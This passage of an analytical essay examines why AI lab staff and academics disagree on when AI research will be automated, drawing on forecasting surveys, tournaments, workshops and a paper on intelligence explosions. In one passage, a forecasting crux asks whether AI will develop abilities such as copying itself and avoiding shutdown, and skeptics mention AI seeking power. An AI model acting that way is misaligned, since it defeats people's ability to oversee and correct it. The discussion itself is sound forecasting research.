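| Both readings are common in every group, as probably happened with "substantially assist" | False agreement, because the wider spread hides a real gap |
| One group reads the definition more broadly than the other | Either direction |
| Researchers treat a predicted vote share as a probability | Either direction, though identical shares can hide very different beliefs |
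| A later panel vote settles the question | Mostly false agreement, because everyone forecasts the same voters |
| The question is about a precise but narrow proxy | False agreement about automated research |
| The question uses a lab's own definition | Probably false disagreement, because staff know better than outsiders what the company counts |

Dropping a misread question, as the LEAP team did, removes its bias but leaves fewer questions on which to compare the groups.

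Most of the flaws in LEAP's questions therefore make its expert groups look more alike, which weakens its finding that they expect similar futures. A survey based on Anthropic's index might instead make the groups look more different. An academic who reads "leads" in its everyday sense of setting the direction would forecast a much lower share than a staff member who knows what level 4 means, even if they agreed about what AI will be able to do. Showing both groups the same ten examples of level-4 work before they forecast would be a simple way to find out how much of the gap comes from that word.

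## Is the remaining gap explained by what lab staff know?

An academic who read ten examples of level-4 work would learn what Anthropic means by "leads" and also something about what Anthropic's systems can do. Lab staff already know what their own company's systems can do, because they use models before the public can and see experimental results that their employers may never publish. According to the information hypothesis, this knowledge is why the two groups' forecasts still differ when both read a question the same way.

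If lab staff's inside knowledge explains the remaining gap, the gap should be widest on near-term questions and shrink when labs release models or publish internal measurements. Lab staff should also have been more accurate than academics on questions that have since resolved.

### How a head start changes a forecast

Suppose a lab's unreleased model is four months ahead of anything the public can use. Academics, who know only the public models and don't allow for the lead, expect AI to pass some test in six months. Lab staff, who have tried the unreleased model, expect it to pass in two. By the same reasoning, if academics expect another event in 120 months, lab staff expect it in 116. The gap is four months in both cases, but that is two-thirds of the academics' forecast for the first event and only 3% of their forecast for the second.

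A head start of a few months can't explain a gap of several years. It also shouldn't always lead lab staff to forecast earlier dates than academics do, because academics can learn from past releases that labs are usually about four months ahead and allow for it. Once they do, knowing about an unreleased model should move staff forecasts earlier only if the model is better than expected, and it could be worse. If lab staff expect faster progress than academics year after year, then either academics keep failing to allow for the lead, unreleased models keep being better than expected, or the gap has some other cause.

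Knowing the *rate* of progress, by contrast, would change distant forecasts more than near ones. Suppose lab staff discover that, because of AI tools, models' time horizons now double every three months instead of every four. An event six doublings away would then come six months sooner (in 18 months instead of 24), and one 30 doublings away would come two and a half years sooner (in 90 months instead of 120). Internal productivity figures and code logs are evidence about the rate, so staff who have seen them could reasonably disagree with academics about the 2030s while agreeing about next year. A gap that widens with distance is therefore evidence that early access to models doesn't explain it, but internal evidence about the speed of research still could.

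### Near and distant questions

There seem to be no published forecasts from lab staff and academics at both short and long range. Among the groups that researchers have compared, forecasts tend to differ more the further ahead they look. In LEAP, experts and superforecasters almost agreed on the best time horizon at the end of 2026 but were two years apart on when it would reach eight hours. In Karger and colleagues' study, economists and AI experts gave the same median growth forecast for 2025–29 but different ones for 2045–49.

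Few people in any of these groups work at a frontier lab, so private information probably does not explain their disagreement. Forecasters who share the same public evidence can still disagree about the distant future. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize. Lifland expected AGI around 2031, and Erdil has argued that it is decades away. One important disagreement between them is over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI, and seeing next year's scores early would not settle that question.

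### When the labs publish

A survey for the website AI Digest shows how much one release can change outsiders' minds. Starting around the end of 2024, respondents forecast AI's scores on several benchmarks a year ahead. The best score on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark was 2% until OpenAI announced that its o3 model had reached about 25%. Epoch reports in its review of the survey that the median forecast made before o3's release was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

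Anyone at OpenAI who saw o3's results early had the kind of knowledge that the information hypothesis describes, and outsiders raised their forecasts sharply once they learned the results too. But the results were also a little misleading, because OpenAI's figure came from its own tests, while the survey question resolved on Epoch's, in which o3's best score was 18.7%. A forecaster who trusted OpenAI's figure would have started about six points too high.

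Model releases can also make outsiders more sceptical. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research lowered their probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible. OpenAI staff who had used GPT-5 before its release could have drawn the same conclusion sooner. For a few months, this better information should have made them less optimistic than outsiders about automation before 2028.

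LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, came close to a natural experiment. Its baseline for the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic staff may have known for some time that the baseline was out of date. If so, any of them on the panel should have given higher forecasts than professors before 8 May and similar ones after it. The Forecasting Research Institute hasn't published that comparison, and it would be weak evidence because the panel included so few people from leading companies and only three days of answers came after the update.

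Detailed internal evidence about the speed of research has only recently become public. OpenAI's intern announcement and Anthropic's index both date from September 2026, three months after the most recent LEAP wave with a published report. Nobody seems to have measured whether they changed academics' forecasts. Better evidence doesn't always change a forecast much. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its model and data were improved and its forecast was reported with more confidence, but the dates moved only slightly earlier.

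### Two forecasts for 2026

Comparing accuracy is the most direct test, because people with better information should make smaller errors. LEAP's experts have already underestimated one benchmark score for 2026, and probably the best time horizon too.

The benchmark score is for the hard programming problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which had olympiad medallists judge how well language models do in programming contests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* collected problems from major contests before solutions appeared online, and at launch the best models solved none of the hard ones without external tools, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. By LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, the top four models had each solved one of the 15 hard problems in the current set. The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts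 to about two problems, and GPT-5.2's 33% to five.

The set is so small that the experts' error for 2026 amounts to three problems. According to a note below the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the top four models had already solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. A quarter of superforecasters did expect more, forecasting at least 60% by 2030.

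The other forecast is for the longest time horizon at 80% success. The median expert expected 3 hours 24 minutes by the end of 2026, and Mythos came within 18 minutes of that with more than seven months left in the year.

| Question for 2026 | Level at the time of the survey | Median expert forecast | Reached within weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | About 7% | 14% | 33% |
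| Longest time horizon at 80% success | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Both questions stay open until the end of 2026. The programming question will resolve at 33% or more, and the time-horizon result can't fall below 3.1 hours unless METR revises its measurement. If horizons double every four months, as one lab researcher assumed in an interview with Field and colleagues, the best model would reach about 12 hours by the end of December. Progress would have to slow abruptly for a forecast of 3.4 hours to be right.

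Even people who work closely with the measurements can be too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR reviewed month-old predictions about AI in 2026 and found that those about software engineering already seemed "much too conservative".

### Who has been more accurate?

LEAP's errors are for all its experts together, so they don't show whether lab staff did better than professors. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it said it would compare the accuracy of different groups of experts as questions resolved, and it expected several questions to resolve by the end of 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), its report on a survey from May and June 2026, still compares only experts, superforecasters and the public. There seems to be no published comparison of accuracy between industry and academic experts, let alone between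 lab staff and machine-learning professors.

The nearest substitute is a 2022 tournament in which the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Kučinskas and colleagues (2025) scored their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that later occurred.

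| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. This could be because specialists know more, or because they are optimistic about technology in their own field. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, includes climate technology results that fit the second explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50, so the experts' greater optimism made them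 less accurate. When AI progress is fast, lab staff could forecast it well because they are well informed or merely because they are optimistic, and a good record on AI alone wouldn't show which.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Reliably detecting a difference that size between lab staff and professors would take about 480 people in each group, far more than LEAP has.

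The tournament also suggests that accuracy on short-term questions is a poor guide to who is right in the long run. Kučinskas and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Those estimates did not cover automated AI research, and only a few of the resolved questions were about AI. Still, a lab researcher who accurately forecasts next year's benchmark scores might be no better than a professor at forecasting when AI will run a research programme.

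### A good record without inside access

The AI Digest survey shows how well people can forecast benchmarks with mostly public information. Its 421 respondents came mainly through X and the site's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which made the group far more bullish than published AI researchers. Some respondents may have worked at labs, but Epoch AI's review doesn't separate them by employer.

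| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

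The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though the FrontierMath median was partly luck because it combined low forecasts from before o3 with high ones from after it. All five medians were for large gains, which did occur. Knowing unreleased results could have improved the typical forecast on these questions only modestly.

The largest error, on Cybench, suggests that lab staff might know more about their companies' plans for testing and disclosure. Many respondents thought labs would avoid reporting strong cybersecurity results because high scores would attract scrutiny. Epoch thinks a similar mistake may explain a small part of why the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which it did. Knowing those plans helps with questions that depend on what a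 company reports, but not with judging how capable its models are.

Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. On the AI research benchmarks, they averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected a later date. That difference is tiny, since scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, and it wasn't statistically significant.

Lab leaders have more inside information than almost anyone, and some of their bold public forecasts have been wrong. In December 2024, Elon Musk, who leads xAI, called it "increasingly likely" that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts. Four were wrong, including one each from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The site picks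 the "loudest" predictions and names no author, so this is weak evidence even about executives.

A forecast by Anthropic will soon provide a better test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's official forecast from March 2025 that AI matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. If such AI doesn't emerge by then, a company with full knowledge of its own models will have been too optimistic about a date less than two years away.

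### Moving together

LEAP's panelists have estimated twice, nine months apart, how AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank on the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table shows the average level that returning participants expected.

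| Group | Wave 1 (mid-2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. We'd expect that if experts had known more in 2025 and superforecasters then caught up as the evidence became public. But members of the public could follow the same news, and they fell further behind the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute hasn't broken down the changes by type of expert, so its published results don't show whether computer scientists caught up with industry.

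Individual forecasts moved much more than the averages. Of the returning participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated panels may help separate real changes of view from this kind of noise.

If lab staff and academics raised their forecasts by the same amount after the same release, they might have copied the same mistake rather than learned the same thing. This probably happened in the AI Digest survey, when respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that figure was four months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion.

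A lab employee who knew the true starting revenue of $6.4 billion would have done better, but not by much. The median forecast implies that revenue would grow to about 3.4 times its starting level in the year. Applying that growth to $6.4 billion gives about $21.8 billion, which removes 40% of the error. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew to about 4.8 times its starting level, faster than almost anyone had expected.

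Shared mistakes also limit how much a large panel can help. Murphy and colleagues note that crowds are usually accurate when their members' judgments are independent and unbiased. If everyone's errors have the same variance and any two people's errors have correlation *r*, then:

Variance of the average forecast's error = individual variance × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Adding lab staff to a panel of academics helps only to the extent that lab staff make different mistakes. If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging 277 forecasts reduces the error variance to 1/277 of an individual's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to about half, and the typical error is 71% of an individual's, however many more people join.

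We have to look at outcomes to tell whether groups agree because they share information or because they share an error. Well-informed groups should miss in both directions about equally often, but forecasters' errors on AI benchmarks have mostly been in one direction. Kučinskas and colleagues' participants were too low on all four AI results in their table, and LEAP's median expert was too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, while the AI Digest respondents were clearly too high on only one benchmark of five. These questions overlap in subject and period, so they provide fewer independent tests than there are questions. But they show that experts and superforecasters can agree and both underestimate progress. If the lab staff on LEAP's panel knew better, their forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro should have been closer to the actual 33% than the professors' were, which the institute can check with data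 it already has.

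## Is the remaining gap a difference in how people forecast?

Lab staff and academics could have the same information and still forecast different dates because they reason from it differently. A lab researcher might extrapolate from the latest measurements, while a professor might ask what usually goes wrong between a promising measurement and a working technology. If those habits were typical of the two groups, the gap would remain even after lab staff had shared everything they know.

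### Trends and bottlenecks

In the written explanations for LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, Murphy and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress usually started from a measured trend. Some cited the steady gains from larger models, more data and more computing power. Others cited METR's time horizons, which one panelist thought were growing four- to tenfold a year, or doubling every three and a half to six months. Many also expected AI to speed up its own development, which would make the trend steeper.

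People who expected slow progress looked for obstacles that would stop the trend, such as energy, the cost of computing power, a shortage of good training data and AI's poor reliability. Some thought that even moderate progress would require a new kind of AI to replace language models. Others reasoned from past promises. One noted that self-driving cars had taken more than 15 years and $100 billion of research and were still expanding city by city. Another recalled a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would soon write 90% of code, and called it "a fantastic dud".

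Both camps sometimes used the same S-curve. Benchmark scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. If the curve is symmetrical, it is steepest halfway to the ceiling. On LEAP's FrontierMath question, one optimist expected gains to speed up as scores approached 50%, which is right if the ceiling is 100%. Pessimists commonly said that the fastest progress was already over. The best score at the time was 19%, so on a symmetrical curve they could be right only if the ceiling was below 38%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%.

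On the Millennium Prize question, many low forecasters started from a base rate, or how often such an event has happened before. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that somebody solves another in the 15 years to 2040 is 1 − *e*^(−15/25), or about 45%, with or without AI. The median expert, at 60%, therefore assumes that AI will make solutions more frequent. High forecasters mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

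Forecasters can use the same method and still reach different answers. Two panelists extended METR's trend and concluded that AI would do software tasks lasting weeks or months by about 2030. One thought this mostly matched the moderate scenario, while the other expected the rapid scenario, with 2030 as the median date.

### From one time horizon to two dates

Suppose Ana and Ben are both forecasting when AI will be able to do a five-week research project, which takes a person about 200 hours. Both start from the 3.1-hour time horizon at 80% success that METR published in May 2026. The horizon has to double about six times to reach 200 hours, since 3.1 × 2⁶ is 198.

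Ana assumes that it will keep doubling every four months. Six doublings take 24 months, so her date is May 2028.

Ben agrees that the next doubling will take four months, but he expects data and chips to become scarce, so that each doubling takes 25% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each one takes *g* times as long as the last, then:

Time for *n* doublings = *d* × (*gⁿ* − 1) ÷ (*g* − 1)

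With *d* = 4, *g* = 1.25 and *n* = 6, Ben gets 45 months. He then adds a two-year lag because METR's tasks have clear goals and research often doesn't. An AI system that can finish a well-specified 200-hour software task may still be unable to decide which experiment is worth running.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Time for six doublings | 24 months | 45 months |
| Lag before the capability counts as research | None | 24 months |
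| Date for a five-week project | May 2028 | February 2032 |
| Date for a year-long project (2,000 hours) | June 2029 | October 2037 |

Ana's and Ben's forecasts are almost four years apart. Ben's slowing trend accounts for 21 months of the gap, and his lag accounts for the other 24. Ana expects a time horizon of about 25 hours by May 2027, and Ben expects about 17. Next year's measurements might not show who is closer, because one unusually strong or weak model could hide that difference. Time-horizon data also wouldn't provide any evidence about Ben's lag.

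The last row of the table shows that moving from a five-week project to a year-long one adds 13 months to Ana's forecast and more than five and a half years to Ben's, because his later doublings are so slow. If academics reason like Ben and also picture a harder task, each difference increases the effect of the other, and giving both groups the same definition closes more of the gap than the difference in definitions alone would seem to explain.

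People who extend trends also disagree among themselves. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extends METR's trend to the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its appendices covers the case where the doublings get shorter. If each doubling were 10% shorter than the last, Ana's six doublings would take under 19 months, ending in December 2027. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, events have moved about 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. If progress were slower than Ana forecast by the same proportion, her 24 months would become 27 to 34.

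LEAP's median expert seems to reason more like Ben. The median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey imply that the horizon at 80% success will double about every seven months until the end of 2026, and then about every three years until it reaches eight hours. These medians come from separate answers, so perhaps no single panelist expects such a sharp slowdown. But if the typical expert had continued the trend, the date for eight hours would have been 2027.

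### Does method follow employer?

The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap is a difference in how people forecast, since most lab staff expected step-by-step improvement to be enough and academics more often named obstacles. LEAP offers little support for this, since its experts disagreed widely but their field of work explained little of the disagreement. But similar forecasts don't show whether industry experts extend trends more often than computer scientists do.

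Murphy and colleagues plan to look for "schools of thought", groups of panelists who give similar forecasts across many questions. They will use an algorithm to find the groups, then read what the members wrote. A school could easily contain lab engineers, economists and professors. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have published the results yet.

A hypothetical example shows how much of the gap forecasting method could explain. Suppose 70% of lab staff and 40% of academics extend trends, while the rest look for bottlenecks. If the first method gives an average forecast of 2029 and the second gives 2036, the difference in method would produce a gap of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 years between the groups. If the actual gap were three years, method would account for 70% of it.

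Even that calculation wouldn't show that method causes the gap. Someone who already expects fast progress will probably find a rising chart more persuasive than a list of obstacles. Many people also use both approaches. One LEAP panelist felt torn between thinking that AI is overhyped and will run out of data, and thinking that people dismiss it because they want to believe intelligence is uniquely human. A survey could ask each person for the three numbers that separate Ana from Ben, instead of sorting people into types: the current doubling time, how it will change, and the lag. If lab staff and academics differed only on the lag, more evidence about time horizons wouldn't help settle their disagreement.

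### When opposed forecasters argue

If the gap exists because one side has overlooked evidence, bringing the two sides together should close it. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice, but with domain experts and generalist forecasters rather than lab staff and academics. Both projects were mainly about the risk of catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence about when AI will automate research.

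The first was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose short-term forecasts Kučinskas and colleagues later scored. Participants worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. According to Longterm Wiki, an unsigned online reference, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, with minimal convergence. The institute later said that debate generally didn't resolve disagreements, which is one reason LEAP has no teams or discussion.

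The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which it reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

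For eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap fell from about 25 points to 20, but the arguments may have done little to narrow it. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the rest of the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

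Participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project were questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5 on average, about 5%. Halving the gap would take about 13 equally good questions even if they were independent, and they probably aren't.

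The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The best questions for the concerned group were about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The skeptics would have responded more to the development of lethal technologies or to real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group thought that near-term economic effects or progress in many of AI's abilities would be very informative.

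The groups agreed about some distant events. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Like the economists and AI experts in Karger and colleagues' study, the two groups expected AI to have similar capabilities but very different effects.

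The institute traced part of the disagreement to worldview. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants trusted such arguments more and started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Similarly, some LEAP panelists think AI is a break with the past, while others think it is the latest technology to attract large promises.

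Lab staff and academics might well converge more than these participants did. The project selected people who strongly disagreed, and no experiment can show before 2100 who is right about 2100, whereas evidence can settle a disagreement about research speed in 2029 within a few years. METR's pilot on AI acceleration was more encouraging, since assuming that AI could do month-long research projects removed most of the gap between experts and superforecasters. The two results aren't directly comparable, because METR assumed that the event had happened, while the 5% figure averages over the possibilities that it does and doesn't happen.

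### A joint paper by lab and academic authors

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is a single account of automated AI research written by people from both sides. They include the academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Because Clark and Pachocki are lab leaders, the paper is better evidence about lab leaders' views than about those of lab staff.

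The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into "months or less". It focuses on acceleration through better software, since new hardware takes years to build. The definition is broad enough to include both a rough doubling of speed (two years of progress in 11 months) and a sixtyfold increase (five years in one month). In a note, the paper acknowledges that a precise definition is tricky and leaves it for future work.

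They agree that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Like Ana, they extend METR's trend. They observe that the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, and that under some tentative extrapolations, AI will be doing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

They also take up objections like Ben's. They list four sources of friction: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow steps such as training runs, which can take three months or more. To examine diminishing returns, they imagine that AI has fully automated research and that better software gives the labs proportionally more automated researchers. If *A* is the quality of the software, then:

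Growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last if the ratio *r* = λ ÷ β is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate *r* for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

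The estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1. The lower end of one interval is about 0.73. With β unchanged, that value makes each doubling take about 21% longer than the one before, close to the 25% Ben assumed. Software quality isn't the same as a time horizon, but the comparison shows that a forecaster can get either acceleration or a slowdown from the same published estimates.

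Chan and colleagues explain why the true value of *r* could be higher or lower than estimated. The historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so estimates based on them may overstate the contribution of software research. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make *r* too low. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on computing power mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow as fast as the largest models. They have no direct evidence on slow steps such as training runs.

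The paper gives no probability for an intelligence explosion, so its authors may still disagree about how likely one is. An author who thinks the chance is 5% and one who thinks it is 60% can both agree that it "could" happen and that governments should prepare. The group is also unlikely to be typical of lab researchers or academics, since a professor who thought the idea far-fetched probably wouldn't sign a paper calling preparation urgent. Asking each author privately for a date and a probability would show how much they agree beyond the paper's wording.

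### Workshops

At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The published findings don't show whether this split was related to where participants worked, but they describe four models of automation that participants may have had in mind.

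| Model | What happens as AI takes over tasks |
|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, explosion | AI does more and more of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next |
| Productivity multiplier, fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but the gains are too small to keep progress accelerating |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the others limit overall progress |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do |

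Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*) times as fast. If AI does 80% of research work a hundred times as fast as people, overall progress is only about 4.8 times as fast, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before. If AI's share rises to 99%, progress is about 50 times as fast. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI does today and still forecast very different rates of progress, because one expects AI's share to stop at 80% and the other expects it to reach 99%.

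Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter, because people with different expectations interpret the same evidence differently. When an AI system struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress see poor software tools that will soon be fixed, allowing a burst of improvement. They also interpret the share of automated tasks differently. An optimist expects each newly automated task to speed up the automation of the next, while a sceptic thinks that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and is getting closer to the ones it can't do.

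Despite this, workshop participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for one. They also agreed that collecting better evidence about automation inside the labs would be valuable. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a separate two-day workshop with 20 participants, which concentrated on the risks of autonomous AI research and how to reduce them, not on when it would arrive.

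One of the indicators proposed by Toner and colleagues could help separate the models. It would support the expanding pie if human researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, and the productivity multiplier if they had less to do each year. Labs could show which is happening by regularly publishing a list of the tasks their researchers still do themselves.

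## Do incentives, culture or self-selection explain what is left?

An employer can affect what researchers forecast without giving them better evidence or a new way of reasoning from it. Researchers may say what helps their company or their career. Their colleagues may gradually persuade them. Or they may have expected fast progress before they applied, and taken the job for that reason. Each of these could leave a gap between lab staff and academics on a well-defined question, but the implications differ. If lab staff forecast what benefits them, outsiders should discount their forecasts. If people who already expect fast progress join labs, then agreement within a lab is better evidence of who joins it than of how fast AI will progress.

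### Separating the three causes

In an invented example, a survey asks five groups in the same month when AI will first run a year-long research project by itself.

| Who answers | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Lab staff, under their own names | 2029 |
| Lab staff, anonymously | 2031 |
| New lab recruits in their first week, anonymously | 2033 |
| Academics, anonymously | 2036 |
| Academics, under their own names | 2038 |

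The named forecasts of lab staff and academics are nine years apart. Incentives account for four of those years, because lab staff publicly give a date two years earlier than they believe, and academics give a date two years later than they believe. Working at a lab accounts for another two years, the difference between recruits and established staff. Self-selection accounts for the last three, the difference between recruits and academics.

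This survey would still leave some doubt. Established staff know things that recruits don't, so the two-year difference between them might come from unreleased results rather than colleagues' enthusiasm. If so, academics' forecasts should move earlier once the lab publishes those results. Academics may also have grown more doubtful during their years at a university, so part of the three-year difference might come from working there. Following PhD students from their first year, including those who later join labs, would show how large that part is.

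There seems to be no published anonymous survey that asks lab staff when they expect automated AI research, and no study that follows researchers as they change employers. The evidence consists of testimony, public statements and a few small polls.

### What the interviewees said

Field and colleagues heard explanations from both sides. All the lab staff reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself. One said that leaders raise the subject and encourage staff to think about it. Another said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI discuss it, whereas academics can't for fear of losing funding. The academics quoted on the point talked about reputation rather than money, unlike this lab employee. The PhD student who expected ridicule said that the same ideas circulate freely in Silicon Valley, and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture: "if you're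 not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough."

A former lab scientist thought the main difference was first-hand experience. People inside the labs remember what the systems could do two and four years earlier, and the arguments that progress would stall, which "just turned out to be false". Lab staff also mentioned that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. More sceptical participants said labs answer to investors rather than reviewers, so they gain by exaggerating. A startup founder estimated that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, though he was explaining why they would release their models to the public, not why they might oversell them.

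*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) later reduced these explanations to selection, closeness to progress, and hype. The paper doesn't count how many people gave each explanation, and people are often poor judges of why they believe something. Some of the explanations also flatter the person giving them, as when a lab researcher said academics seem less clued in than much of the general public. Lab staff who say their employers attract believers, and a professor who says his profession rewards criticism, deserve a little more weight because they cast doubt on their own side.

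Most lab staff saw a clear path to automation even in anonymous interviews, so they were probably not just repeating a line for investors. Several academics, who were also anonymous, still expected major obstacles, which suggests that fear of ridicule doesn't fully explain their doubts either. Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure of facing an interviewer, though, and one funded by an AI safety programme might have expected participants to take the subject seriously.

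Clark, whose forecast is among the boldest, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, that his reasoning comes primarily from public information, such as research papers and released products. A professor could have read the same papers. But Clark can't publish Anthropic's confidential results, so he would have to argue from public evidence even if those results had persuaded him.

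### Lab leaders against the panel

Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's forecasts with public statements by the heads of frontier labs. Their nearest matches show a large difference.

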